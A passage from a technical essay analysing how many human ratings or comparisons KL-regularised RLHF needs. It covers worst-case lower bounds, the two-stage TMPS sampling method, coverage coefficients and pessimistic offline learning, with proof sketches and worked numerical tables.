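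The theorem's two conditions keep c below 1/4, which the calculation requires because it uses the loose bound 16c². The same proof also covers η of 4 or less, where it gives ηM/(2048ε) as long as ε is at most η/1,024. Some upper limit on ε proportional to η is unavoidable, because the reference policy already has a gap of at most η/8 without any ratings.

For example, with 1,000 prompts, η = 5 and ε = 0.001, c is 0.113 and choosing by coin toss loses 0.0079 on each prompt. The bound is then at least 2,441 ratings, or between two and three per prompt. With that many, the learner may still be wrong on a quarter of the prompts, for an average loss of 0.002.

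### How many functions are in the class?

The proof gives a lower bound as a multiple of M, which must be converted to log N_R to match the theorem. Each outcome of the M coin flips corresponds to one reward function, so the class has 2^M functions. Any two of them differ by c at some response, and c is at least 64ε in both regimes, so no single function can be within ε of both. An ε-cover therefore needs a separate function for each member of the class. Hence N_R(ε) = 2^M, and log N_R(ε) is M · log 2, or about 0.69M. The lower bound for small ε is then η · log N_R / (1,420ε), which agrees with the theorem.

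The last line of the proof in the paper's appendix has N_R(ε) = M instead. This must be a slip, because it would make the lower bound proportional to the number of functions rather than its logarithm. With 30 prompts the class contains about a billion functions, but a method only has to settle 30 yes-or-no questions, and an average of η/(8ε) ratings for each is about enough. Replacing N_R by its logarithm corrects the line up to a constant factor, and the slip doesn't affect the theorem's bound on the number of samples.

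The theorem also states that the hard problem's data coverage coefficient D² is at most of order N_R. The appendix gives the correct order, M, which is exponentially smaller. If two reward functions differ on a single prompt, they disagree by c on both of its responses. Their squared disagreement is c² on that prompt and c²/M on average over all prompts, a ratio of M. Pairs that differ on more prompts have a smaller ratio, so D² is exactly M. With 30 prompts, the theorem allows a coefficient of about a billion, but the actual one is 30.

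The printed statement is still true, because "order N_R at most" is only an upper limit, but it could wrongly suggest that the problem is hard because the reference policy covers the reward class extremely badly. The learner needs many ratings because it must learn M separate facts from noisy judgements, and a better reference policy would not change that. D² would be M under any data-collecting policy, since the two reward functions disagree equally on both responses.

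### What the bound does and does not rule out

Theorem 3.6 is a worst-case result. For each M there is a reward class with 2^M functions that requires this many ratings, but other classes of the same size can need far fewer. Consider the class in which both responses to a prompt have the same reward, either 0.4 or 0.6, chosen independently for each prompt. This class also has 2^M members and the same covering number for small ε, but the Gibbs policy equals the reference policy for every member, so the learner needs no ratings. The covering number includes differences between reward functions that do not affect the best policy.

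Each prompt in the hard problem also has to be learned separately, whereas a reward model for a language system can learn from one mathematics question how to judge another. The bound allows for such generalisation, because shared structure makes log N_R smaller. A reward that is a weighted sum of d known features can contain a hard problem of this kind with about d − 1 prompts (one feature for the common reward level and one for each coin), which gives a lower bound of order ηd/ε however many prompts there are in total. But to apply the formula, a developer would need to know log N_R for human judgements of text, which the theorem does not help to estimate.

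The constants are also too loose for planning data collection. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the lower bound was 2,441 ratings. The calculation for two responses in the previous section gives an expected gap of at most η/(8n) after n ratings of a prompt, so about 625 ratings per prompt are enough, or 625,000 in total, which is 256 times the lower bound. Much of the difference comes from loose steps in the proof. Using the actual information in a rating instead of 16c², and choosing c to maximise the bound, raises the lower bound to roughly 45,000 and reduces the factor to about 14. The theorem is still useful for understanding how the requirement scales. When ε is small, doubling η, doubling log N_R or halving ε each doubles the number of ratings that the hardest problems require.

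The proof bounds the average gap, whereas the definition of sample complexity asks for a gap of at most ε with high probability. A learner could meet that definition and still have a large average gap if its rare failures were severe enough. Rare failures have a limited effect here because the share of prompts on which the learner is wrong never exceeds 1. If a learner kept its gap within ε nine times out of ten, its average share of wrong prompts would be at most about 0.23. This is less than a quarter, so by the argument above the learner would still need at least M/(32c²) ratings.

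The bound applies only to the regularised objective. The worst case for raw reward is still the classical 1/ε², so the theorem does not give the minimum number of ratings needed to improve a model's answers by a given amount.

In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues describe their lower bounds as matching. For small enough ε, the upper and lower bounds match in η, ε and log N_R. But the upper bounds also contain the coverage coefficient, the range of the rewards and the permitted failure probability δ, none of which appears in the lower bound. We therefore cannot tell from the coin-toss problem whether the number of samples must depend on those quantities for every method, or whether they come from this method and its analysis.

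In the proof, the learner can choose responses freely, so the bound also applies to a more restricted learner that has only a fixed dataset from the reference policy. For that setting, Ji and colleagues give an upper bound proportional to η/ε, with an extra factor for coverage, that holds for η up to about 1/ε. In their paper on regret, they show that the corresponding lower bound on regret for a bandit with K actions is of order ηK · log T.

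### The same bound for comparisons

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, under the same conditions, when the learner sees comparisons instead of ratings (Theorem 4.6). They keep the coin-toss problem but give the better response a reward of c and the worse one a reward of 0, and the learner now sees which of two responses a judge prefers under the Bradley-Terry model. The proof changes only in how much information one judgement provides. In one world the judge prefers the first response with probability σ(c), and in the other with probability σ(−c). The KL divergence between these two possibilities is c · tanh(c/2), or about c²/2, which they bound by c². The objective is the same, so a wrong guess causes the same loss as before, and for ε below 1/(64η) they obtain T ≥ ηM/(512ε). This constant is larger than the one for ratings partly because they bound the information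 more tightly and partly because a comparison provides less information here, about a quarter as much as a 0-or-1 rating. All the rewards in this problem lie below 1/4, where a judge's choices are close to coin tosses, so the theorem does not show how the number of comparisons grows when rewards span a wide range.

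## How does collecting reference-policy data first attain the bound?

The squared-error bound gives the 1/ε rate only if the reward estimate R̂ is accurate under the Gibbs policy of f, where f is a reward function between R̂ and R⋆. The learner cannot sample from that policy, so Zhao and colleagues collect ratings in two batches, a method they call two-stage mixed-policy sampling (TMPS). The first batch comes from the reference policy and gives a rough reward estimate. The second comes from the Gibbs policy of the rough estimate, which is close enough to f's policy to use in its place.

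### Coverage as agreement between reward functions

The data coverage coefficient D² is the smallest number for which

[R(x, a) − R′(x, a)]² ≤ D² · E_ref[(R − R′)²]

holds for every pair of reward functions R and R′ in the class, every prompt x, and every response a that the reference policy can produce. The left side is the squared disagreement at one point. On the right is the average squared disagreement when prompts arrive as usual and the reference policy answers them. The true reward is itself in the class, so when D² is small, an estimate that is close to R⋆ on average over reference-policy data is also close to it at every single response.

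Suppose one prompt has K equally likely responses and no structure links their rewards. Two reward functions that differ by u on only one response have a squared disagreement of u² there and u²/K on average, a ratio of K. No pair can have a larger ratio, because the largest squared disagreement always contributes at least 1/K of its value to the average. So D² = K, which is 2 in the running example. When the responses are not equally likely, D² is one divided by the probability of the rarest response, so it is a million if that response appears once in a million attempts.

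D² can be far smaller when the rewards of different responses are related. Suppose the reward is a weight θ times a single known feature, which equals 0.5 for the common responses and 1 for the one-in-a-million response. Ratings of the common responses determine θ, and therefore the reward of the rare response too. The squared disagreement at the rare response is about four times the average, so D² is about 4, however rare that response is.

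With d features, the reward is R(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) lists the features and θ their weights. Let Σ = E_ref[φφᵀ] be the matrix of average products of features on reference-policy data. Two reward functions whose weights differ by v have a squared disagreement of (v · φ)² at one point and vᵀΣv on average. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the ratio of the two, which gives

D² ≤ the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over all prompts and responses.

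For any reference policy, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ averages exactly d over the policy's data, so its largest value is at least d. G-optimal design, a classical result about experiments, shows how to choose sampling probabilities that bring the largest value down to d. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some reference policy achieves a D² of order d.

That conclusion depends on the distribution of prompts, which the reference policy doesn't control. If one prompt in 10,000 involves a feature that no other prompt involves, D² is at least 10,000 under every reference policy, even with only two features in total. In RLHF, moreover, nobody designs the reference policy to cover a feature space.

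The definition is demanding because it covers every response that the reference policy can produce. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text, so without structure in the reward class D² would be extremely large. Ji and colleagues' paper on offline bandits calls the condition a strict form of uniform coverage. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which shares several authors with TMPS, describes the assumption as relatively strong and incompatible with practical RLHF. It is hard to judge how far that is right because Zhao and colleagues do not estimate D² for any real reward model.

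### The two stages

For ratings, TMPS works as follows.

1. Draw m prompts, sample one response to each from the reference policy, and have people rate the responses.
2. Fit a reward function R̂₁ to these m ratings by least squares.
3. Compute the Gibbs policy of R̂₁. This is the intermediate policy.
4. Draw n new prompts, sample one response to each from the intermediate policy, and have people rate these too.
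5. Fit a reward function R̂ by least squares to all m + n ratings.
6. Output the Gibbs policy of R̂.

The learner changes its sampling policy only once, adds no bonus for uncertain responses, and computes no confidence intervals. But it must fix m in advance, which requires upper bounds on D² and the size of the reward class. The procedure includes no check for whether the learner's guess is too low.

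Theorem 3.8 gives the batch sizes for rewards between 0 and B:

m of order η²D² · B² · log(N_R/δ), and n of order (η/ε) · B² · log(N_R/δ).

With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the output policy then has a gap of at most a constant times ε. For B = 1 and a fixed δ, the total number of ratings is of order

(η²D² + η/ε) · log N_R.

A version for comparisons has the same two stages, with maximum likelihood in place of least squares.

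### Why a rough first estimate is enough

The proof begins with an ordinary regression bound. After m ratings of reference-policy responses, the least-squares fit satisfies, with high probability,

E_ref[(R̂₁ − R⋆)²] ≤ 43B² · log(2N_R/δ)/m,

plus a small rounding term that appears because the proof replaces an infinite reward class by a finite cover. Zhao and colleagues set m to at least 128η²D²B² · log(2N_R/δ). The first term is then about a third of 1/(η²D²), and the rounding term has to fit into the remainder. (With the cover that they specify, it slightly overshoots. A cover about four times finer repairs this and affects only a logarithm.)

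So the average squared error is at most 1/(η²D²). By the definition of D², the squared error at any single response is at most D² times that, and therefore

|R̂₁(x, a) − R⋆(x, a)| ≤ 1/η for every prompt and every response that the reference policy can produce.

The proof uses the coverage assumption to obtain this uniform bound, and nowhere else.

The final estimate R̂ must satisfy the same bound, so step 5 reuses the old ratings. The refit keeps the sum of squared errors over all m + n points small. No term is negative, so the sum over the first m points is also small, and the argument above applies to R̂. If the learner refitted on the second batch alone, R̂ could be accurate on the responses the intermediate policy favours but very wrong on those it rarely produces.

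The next step compares policies. If two reward functions differ by at most u everywhere, their weights exp(ηR) differ by a factor of at most e^(ηu). The normalising constants differ by at most the same factor, so the two Gibbs policies give any response probabilities within a factor e^(2ηu) of each other. Here f lies between R̂ and R⋆, so it is within 1/η of R⋆. R̂₁ is also within 1/η of R⋆, which puts f and R̂₁ within 2/η of each other. Setting u = 2/η gives

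π_f(a|x) ≤ e⁴ · π_mid(a|x) for every prompt and response,

where π_f is the Gibbs policy of f and π_mid is the intermediate policy. The factor e⁴ is about 55. It is large, but it does not depend on the reference policy, the reward class, η or ε.

The squared-error bound now finishes the proof. Write Δ for R̂ − R⋆, as before. An average of squares under π_f is at most 55 times the same average under π_mid, so

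gap ≤ η · E_f[Δ²] ≤ 55η · E_mid[Δ²].

The second batch came from π_mid, so regression directly bounds the last average at order log N_R/n. The gap is therefore of order ε when n is of order η · log N_R/ε, with no further coverage coefficient.

The tolerance 1/η is the natural one. Suppose that R̂₁ underrates an excellent response by 1 but gets the other rewards right. The intermediate policy may then produce that response up to e^η times too rarely, a factor of about 148 for η = 5 and 5 × 10²¹ for η = 50. The second batch would contain few or no examples of it, and the mistake would carry over to the final policy. If the error is only 1/η, the odds are wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and the second batch still contains plenty of examples to correct the estimate.

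If the learner chooses a stricter tolerance, with errors of at most 0.1/η, the factor of 55 falls to about 1.5, but stage one needs 100 times as many samples. This lowers the total when ε is very small, because stage two then accounts for nearly all of the samples.

### Added, not multiplied

Consider what happens if the learner takes all its ratings from the reference policy. The only route from the average error on that data to the error under π_f then goes through D². For a gap of ε, the bound needs a squared error of at most ε/η at every response, so the average squared error has to be at most ε/(ηD²). This takes on the order of

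ηD² · log N_R/ε

ratings. The coverage coefficient multiplies the part that grows as ε shrinks.

TMPS also needs a uniform error bound, but a much weaker one. The squared error at each response only has to be below 1/η², regardless of the final accuracy required. Coverage therefore adds a single term, η²D² · log N_R, to the sample count.

Stage one still depends on ε, but only logarithmically. The final fit uses all m + n ratings, and its rounding term grows with their total number. A smaller ε means a larger n, which requires a finer cover and therefore a larger log N_R in both stages.

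The table assumes one prompt with five responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and η = 5. D² is then 5. The policy coverage coefficient C is also 5, because no policy can give a response more than five times its reference probability of one fifth. The last two columns are for reference-policy data alone, the first using the squared-error bound and the second using the older bound of order C²/ε².

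| ε | Stage one (η²D²) | Stage two (η/ε) | TMPS total | One batch (ηD²/ε) | Older bound (C²/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 125 | 50 | 175 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 125 | 500 | 625 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 125 | 5,000 | 5,125 | 25,000 | 25,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 125 | 50,000 | 50,125 | 250,000 | 2,500,000,000 |

At ε = 0.001, TMPS needs on the order of 5,000 ratings, compared with 25,000 if a factor of 5 multiplied the bound and 25 million under the older analysis. Stage one accounts for only 2.4% of TMPS's total.

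These figures leave out the constants and logarithms, which are large. The constant of 128 alone turns 125 into 16,000. For five unrelated rewards at ε = 0.001, the proof needs a cover so fine that the logarithm is about 80. Taken literally, the proof requires roughly a million ratings in stage one and a billion in stage two. Making ε ten times smaller adds about 5 × log 10, or 11.5, to the logarithm, so stage one grows by about a seventh and stage two by a factor of about eleven.

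Two-stage collection also gains less over a single batch in this example than the table suggests. For two responses, simple averages of n ratings gave an expected gap of at most η/(8n). For K equally likely responses, the same calculation gives at most about η(K − 1)/(8n), so around 2,500 ratings from the reference policy are enough here. Ratings from the intermediate policy would do no better, because a uniform reference policy already covers all five responses as evenly as possible. The table's fivefold saving in ratings comes from comparing two upper bounds, and a learner with five equally likely responses would not see it in practice.

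Two-stage collection saves ratings when the reference policy rarely gives a good response. Suppose there are two responses, and the reference policy gives the better one only 1% of the time, though its reward is higher by 0.9. With η = 5, the optimal policy gives it 48% of the time. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, a learner that uses only reference-policy ratings needs about 16,000 of them for an expected gap of 0.001, because only one in a hundred concerns the better response.

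A two-stage learner can stop the first batch after about 630 ratings, when the typical error in the estimated difference has fallen to 0.2, which is 1/η. If the error is no larger than that, the intermediate policy gives the better response between 25% and 71% of the time, and about 830 ratings from such a policy are enough for the second batch. The total is around 1,500 ratings, less than a tenth of what a single batch needs. With D² = 100, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem's formula gives 2,500 + 5,000 ratings for two stages and 500,000 for one batch. The formula overstates the saving but correctly predicts that two stages need fewer ratings.

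Zhao and colleagues could not obtain an additive coverage term under every definition of coverage. Their Corollary 3.13 replaces D² with a policy coverage coefficient C, which bounds how many times more likely any policy in a certain KL ball around the reference policy can be to give a response than the reference policy itself. Both batches then need on the order of Cη · log N_R/ε samples, so the coefficient multiplies the bound again. This still improves on C²/ε² as long as η is well below C/ε. The difference probably arises because D² controls the error at each prompt, whereas policy coverage controls only the average over prompts, so the intermediate policy could be far from the optimum on a few unusual prompts. Neither type of coverage implies the other, and the paper leaves open whether an additive term is possible under policy coverage.

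### Where the upper and lower bounds agree

How closely the bounds that Zhao and colleagues call matching agree depends on ε. For ε below 1/η, dividing the upper bound by the lower bound of order η · log N_R/ε, and ignoring constants and the other logarithms, leaves

1 + ηD²ε.

The two bounds therefore agree only when ε is below about 1/(ηD²). In the five-response example this threshold is 0.04, and an accuracy of 0.001 is well below it. The lower bound holds even for learners that update after every rating, so in this range a learner that collects data in two batches needs the same order of samples as the best fully adaptive learner.

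When ε is above the threshold, stage one contributes most of the upper bound, so the bound hardly changes with ε. In the coin-toss problem behind the lower bound, D² is 1,000 when there are 1,000 prompts, and with η = 5 the threshold is 0.0002. At ε = 0.001, stage one contributes 25,000 · log N_R and stage two 5,000 · log N_R, so the upper bound is six times the lower one. This problem doesn't need a separate first stage, because averaging reference-policy ratings for each prompt already matches the order of the lower bound. The extra term in this case therefore comes from the method and its proof. Neither theorem settles whether some other problem requires η²D² · log N_R ratings.

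The mismatch is worse under weak regularisation. With η = 1,000, D² = C = 5 and ε = 0.003, the minimum is about 111,000 times log N_R, the same as without a penalty, while stage one alone takes 5 million times log N_R. The older analysis needs only about 2.8 million, and a single batch with the squared-error bound about 1.7 million. Once ε exceeds 1/η, one batch from the reference policy has a better guarantee than TMPS. Ji and colleagues accordingly list no guarantee for TMPS in the weak-regularisation regime of their comparison.

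The factor log N_R also measures different things in the two bounds. In the lower bound, the class grows only by adding prompts with two responses each. With a single prompt, the construction gives no more than order η/ε for any number of responses. In the upper bound, log N_R for one prompt whose K responses have unrelated rewards is about K times another logarithm, so stage two needs on the order of ηK/ε samples. In the five-response example, log N_R therefore contains a factor of at least 5.

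A newer lower bound closes most of this gap. In their paper on regret, Ji and colleagues construct problems in which the rewards of half the responses are uncertain and each mistake adds to the loss. They conclude that K responses require on the order of ηK/ε samples. The same paper lists TMPS as lacking a matching lower bound, even for bandits with K actions. That seems too harsh when responses are equally likely and ε is below 1/(ηK), because stage two then accounts for most of the samples and needs on the order of ηK/ε, up to logarithmic factors. It is fairer when the reference policy is lopsided, since D² can then be very large for a handful of responses, and the bounds agree only over a tiny range of ε.

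### Explore-then-commit and hybrid learning

TMPS resembles explore-then-commit, a simple bandit strategy in which the learner explores for a set number of rounds, picks the policy that looks best, and follows it without learning any more. That learner must reach its final accuracy from exploratory data alone, so under the squared-error bound it needs as many ratings as a single batch, ηD² · log N_R/ε. TMPS also explores once and then fixes a policy, but it keeps collecting ratings under that policy and learns from them at the end, so exploration only has to find roughly the right policy.

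TMPS shares one weakness with explore-then-commit. It uses the same intermediate policy for the whole second batch, however large the batch is. The uniform error bound limits that policy's gap to 1/(2η), which is 0.1 for η = 5. Over 5,000 ratings the gaps could add up to 500, and the total would grow in proportion to the length of the batch. This would matter if each response went to a real user, but not if paid labellers judge responses to stored prompts. Theorem 3.8 doesn't cover the total loss during learning.

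Hybrid learning starts from an existing dataset and adds data over a series of online rounds, which is closer to industrial practice. Zhao and colleagues point out that when there are A possible responses, such a method needs on the order of A online rounds, whereas TMPS changes its policy once. Each change requires training a new policy and organising new labelling, so fewer rounds are a practical advantage even when the number of ratings is the same.

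They also argue that hybrid bounds depend on both the coverage coefficient and the complexity of the reward class, while their own depends only on coverage. This overstates the contrast, since log N_R appears in both stages of TMPS. For a linear reward whose weights can vary in every direction, D² is at least d, so the coverage term also depends on the dimension.

Xiong and colleagues analyse a hybrid method under a partial-coverage assumption, which they note implicitly requires the offline dataset to be comparable in size to all the online data together. In TMPS, by contrast, the reference-policy batch's share of the total data goes to zero as ε shrinks. Xiong and colleagues expected intermediate policies to cover the optimal policy much better than the offline data does, but they gave only a qualitative argument. The factor e⁴ in the proof of TMPS makes that expectation precise, but the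 proof assumes that D² is finite, and the number of samples needed in stage one depends on D².

Most hybrid results have slower rates. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) surveys work on ordinary reinforcement learning and mentions a result that reduces the leading term from 1/ε² to 1/ε^(8/5) if the offline data has good coverage and the number of online samples is not large. At ε = 0.001, this lowers the term from a million to about 63,000, ignoring other factors, while 1/ε would be 1,000. The paper also notes that with poor coverage, a hybrid learner can have higher regret than a purely online one.

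*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) treats RLHF with d features and proves a gap of order d/√T after T rounds for any offline dataset, which corresponds to d²/ε² samples. The bound improves as the offline data covers more directions of the feature space, and the data can help even if it contains none of the optimal policy's responses. TMPS has a better rate in ε, but its guarantee does not improve gradually in this way. Theorem 3.8 requires stage one to make the reward estimate accurate to within 1/η everywhere, and it gives no guarantee if the first batch is too small to achieve this.

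## Is one round of reference-policy data enough?

TMPS needs people to judge a second batch of responses, drawn from a new policy. A developer with only a fixed dataset of rated reference-policy responses cannot collect that batch, but can still get the 1/ε rate. However, a coverage coefficient then multiplies the whole bound instead of adding one term to it, and in the worst case no offline method avoids this. How many more samples this requires depends on which policies the data must cover and on the kind of penalty in the objective.

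### Which policies must the data cover?

A policy coverage coefficient is the largest value of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all prompts and responses, but papers differ in which policies π they include.

The global coverage coefficient is the worst case over all policies, including one that always gives the response the reference policy is least likely to give. The coefficient is therefore one divided by the reference policy's probability of that response, however good or bad the response is.

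Local coverage includes only policies whose KL divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts, is within a set limit. Zhao and colleagues take this definition from *The Importance of Online Data*, a 2024 paper by Song and colleagues. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 2η. The Gibbs policy of any such reward function has a divergence of at most η, so every policy the learner could output is within the limit.

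Single-policy coverage concerns only the optimal policy π⋆. Its coefficient, C⋆, is at most the local coverage coefficient, which is at most the global one.

C⋆ also has a ceiling that the other two lack. The ratio for the optimal policy is exp(ηR⋆)/Z. With rewards between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most e^η, and Z is at least 1 because it averages numbers that are all at least 1. Hence

C⋆ ≤ e^η,

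which is 148 for η = 5 and about 5 × 10²¹ for η = 50.

The three coefficients can differ greatly. For example, we can set η = 5 in the running example, give the two responses rewards of 1 and 0.8, and add a third response with reward 0 that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts. The global coefficient is then 1,000,000. The local coefficient is about 760,000, because a policy inside the KL ball can give the third response about 76% of the time. C⋆ is only 1.5, because the optimal policy does not favour the third response and gives the best one 73% of the time instead of 50%.

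The local coefficient is so large because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Song and colleagues need coverage only for Gibbs policies. The ceiling of e^η applies to all of these because the argument above works for any reward function between 0 and 1. The KL ball therefore includes many policies that the analysis never uses.

D² can be small when the local coverage coefficient is large, and vice versa. In the earlier example with a single known feature and a one-in-a-million response, D² is about 4, while the local coefficient is about 760,000 at η = 5. The reverse happens with 1,000 equally likely prompts, each with two equally likely responses and no structure linking their rewards. No policy can give a response more than twice as often as the reference does, so every policy coverage coefficient is at most 2. But D² is 2,000, because two reward functions can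 differ at just one of the 2,000 prompt-response pairs.

### Local coverage multiplies the bound

Corollary 3.13 of Zhao and colleagues gives TMPS a bound of order Cη · log N_R/ε under local coverage C. The same order follows for a single batch of reference-policy data. The reward function f in the squared-error bound, which lies between the estimate and the truth, has a Gibbs policy inside the KL ball, so

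gap ≤ η · E_f[Δ²] ≤ ηC · E_ref[Δ²],

and the last average is of order log N_R/n. The second batch plays no part in this argument, so the corollary gives no reason to collect one.

The ceiling e^η can replace C in the same argument. One batch and a plain least-squares fit then need at most on the order of ηe^η · log N_R/ε ratings, with no coverage assumption. Wu and colleagues proved a bound of this form for comparisons in 2025. The extra factor of e^η might be tolerable at η = 5, where it is about 148, but at η = 50 it is about 5 × 10^21, which makes the bound useless.

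Zhao and colleagues left open whether policy coverage can enter as an additive term. Theorem 3.8 partly answers this question under global coverage. With S equally likely prompts, D² is at most S times the global coefficient, so the coverage term is additive but contains an extra factor S. This result is useful when there are few prompts, but not for language models, where prompts rarely repeat. The offline papers of 2025 and 2026 described below don't settle the question either, because their learner never collects a second batch.

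### Pessimism with a squared error

With a fixed dataset, a learner can't sample from anything close to f's policy, so it seems to need data that covers every policy f might lead to. Qingyue Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, found a way to replace f's policy with the optimal one. (Heyang Zhao, who led the paper on TMPS, is a different person.) Their algorithm, KL-PCB, has three steps.

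1. Fit a reward function to the whole dataset by least squares.
2. At every prompt and response, subtract a penalty for uncertainty, β · D(x, a).
3. Output the Gibbs policy of the reduced reward.

D(x, a)² is the ratio that defines D², evaluated at prompt x and response a instead of at the worst pair. The number β is a confidence width, with β² of order log N_R/n. If no structure links the rewards, D(x, a)² is one divided by the probability that a random data point is that pair, so the learner subtracts more for rarer responses. With d features, the learner can estimate D(x, a)² from the covariance of the features. For neural networks, the paper refers to heuristics.

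Suppose η = 50, the common response has reward 0.5, and a harmful response with reward 0 appears once in a million attempts. A dataset of 10,000 ratings probably contains no example of the harmful response, so least squares may give it any reward the class allows, including 1. With a reward of 1, the Gibbs policy would favour it over the common response by odds of about 72,000 to 1. The penalty prevents this by pushing the harmful response's estimated reward far below zero. At η = 5 the same mistake would be harmless, since the odds would still be about 80,000 to 1 against the harmful response.

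Subtracting a penalty is the pessimism that Xiong and colleagues had already used, and the newer proof combines it with the squared-error bound. With high probability the reduced reward R̂ lies below R⋆ everywhere, so the error Δ = R̂ − R⋆ is never positive. Now move gradually from R⋆ to R̂ and watch the Gibbs policy. The reward falls most where the error is largest, so the policy shifts away from exactly those responses, and the average squared error under the policy can only go down. In symbols, its rate of change along the path is

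η · (E[Δ³] − E[Δ²] · E[Δ]),

averaged over prompts, which is never positive when Δ ≤ 0. The average is therefore largest at the start of the path, where the policy is π⋆, and

gap ≤ η · E_π⋆[Δ²].

The unknown f has gone. Since |Δ| is at most twice the penalty, the gap is at most 4ηβ² times the average of D(x, a)² over the optimal policy's responses. Call that average D⋆². For small enough ε, KL-PCB then needs on the order of

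ηD⋆² · log N_R/ε

ratings. The improvement over D² comes from averaging over what the optimal policy does instead of taking the worst case over everything the reference policy could do. In the three-response example D² is a million, while D⋆² is about 2.

### Why an offline learner has to pay for coverage

The same paper has a lower bound. For any η above 4 log 2 (about 2.8) and any C between 2 and e^(η/4), there is a problem with C⋆ at most C on which every offline method needs at least the order of

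min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · C · log N_R

ratings, once ε is small enough. Foster and colleagues had shown earlier in 2025 that a learner needs at least the order of C⋆ samples, which would have been compatible with an added coverage term. The new bound has C multiplying η/ε.

The hard problem is a lopsided version of the coin-toss problem. Each of S equally likely prompts has a common response and a rare one, which the reference policy gives with probability 1/C. The common response has a known reward. The rare response's reward is higher by log(C − 1)/η, plus or minus a small δ, and a separate coin toss for each prompt decides the sign. The log(C − 1)/η term exactly cancels the rarity, so the optimal policy gives the rare response about half the time, slightly more or less depending on the coin.

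For each prompt, the learner needs on the order of 1/δ² ratings of the rare response to find out which way the coin fell. A dataset of n ratings contains only about n/(SC) of these per prompt, so n must be at least of order SC/δ². A learner that gets the coins wrong falls short of the optimum by an amount of order ηδ², as in the original coin-toss problem. Choosing δ² of order ε/η makes this shortfall just larger than ε, so n must be at least of order ηSC/ε. The class has 2^S reward functions, so S is of order log N_R.

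The factor C arises because the dataset is fixed. If the learner could choose which responses to have rated, it would select only the rare ones, and C would disappear.

The theorem covers only a narrow range of C when regularisation is strong. The upper limit is about 3.5 for η = 5 and 148 for η = 20. Some upper limit is unavoidable, because C⋆ never exceeds e^η.

In their introduction, Qingyue Zhao and colleagues describe single-policy coverage as "both sufficient and necessary" for the 1/ε rate. This slightly overstates the result, because the upper bound contains D⋆² and the lower bound contains C⋆. An appendix gives an example with three responses in which the reward of the third is always the sum of the other two. The reference policy almost never gives the third response, but the optimal policy gives it half the time. C⋆ can then be arbitrarily large, while D⋆² stays below 12, since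 ratings of the first two responses determine the third reward. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which means only that some problem with a given C⋆ is hard. Conversely, with A unrelated responses per prompt, D⋆² can be as large as S × A × C⋆, up to a constant, which makes the upper bound much larger than the lower one.

### Unrelated rewards, where the answer is nearly complete

Ji and colleagues closed this second mismatch for the case of S prompts with A responses each and no structure linking the rewards. They kept KL-PCB but changed the penalty to one of order 1/√N(x, a), where N(x, a) is the number of times response a to prompt x appears in the data. The original penalty has to hold for the whole reward class at once, so it contains log N_R, which is of order S × A here. The new penalty only has to hold for each prompt-response pair's average reward separately, so it contains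 only log(S × A). This removes a factor of S × A from the bound.

The rest of the calculation is short. The squared penalty at a response is of order one divided by its expected count, n · d(x) · π_ref(a|x), where d(x) is the probability of the prompt. Averaging over the optimal policy cancels d(x) and leaves, up to logarithms,

gap of order (η/n) · Σ π⋆(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ ηSAC⋆/n,

with the sum running over all prompts and responses. A separate argument, which uses the first power of the error, gives √(SAC⋆/n) whatever the value of η.

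They also proved lower bounds that match the upper bounds in every range, up to logarithmic factors, provided C⋆ is not too close to its maximum. The table lists the smallest gap that any offline method can guarantee over all problems with a given C⋆. The example has one prompt, A = 10, C⋆ = 10 and η = 20, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Number of ratings n | Best guaranteed gap | Example |
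|---|---|---|
| Below SAC⋆ | Order 1 | n below 100 |
| Between SAC⋆ and η²SAC⋆ | √(SAC⋆/n) | n = 10,000: 0.1 |
| Around η²SAC⋆ | 1/η | n = 40,000: 0.05 |
| Above η²SAC⋆ | ηSAC⋆/n | n = 400,000: 0.005 |

Read as a sample complexity, this is ηSAC⋆/ε for ε below 1/η and SAC⋆/ε² above it.

For small η, the hard problem makes many rewards uncertain at once and lets the mistakes add up, as in the same group's lower bound on regret. For large η, the bound includes a factor A that is absent from the SC/ε² samples an ordinary offline bandit needs, even though such a weak penalty should make little difference. The factor appears because the two problems treat ties differently. Suppose nine responses are equally likely under the reference policy and three of them tie for best. In an ordinary bandit, one optimal policy always gives the same best response, which makes the coverage ratio 9. Under a KL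 penalty, however weak, the optimum spreads evenly over all three, and the ratio is 3. The factor A makes up for the regularised problem's smaller coefficient, so that problem is no harder than the ordinary one.

For this reason, a standard proof that compares two problems with different single best responses gives too weak a bound. Ji and colleagues instead counted over all arrangements in which several responses tie for best. In an ordinary bandit with a uniform reference policy, they found that K bad responses out of A lead to a gap of order K/√(An). Setting K to two thirds of A gives the bound they needed.

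So for finite tables of unrelated rewards, KL-PCB is close to the best possible offline method in the worst case, and the factor C⋆ cannot be removed. The exact dependence on coverage is left to future work for reward classes with structure, including any that resemble a reward model for text.

### Other penalties change the coverage factor

The factor C⋆ is specific to the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref). This penalty is one of the f-divergences, which average a convex function f(t) of the ratio t = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over reference-policy responses. KL(π ‖ π_ref), often called the reverse KL divergence, has f(t) = t log t. The χ² divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, and the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), has f(t) = −log t.

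For any of these, the optimal policy satisfies R(a) = λ + f′(t)/η at every response it uses, where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. With λ held fixed, a small error in R(a) therefore changes the probability of that response by

η · π_ref(a)/f″(t)

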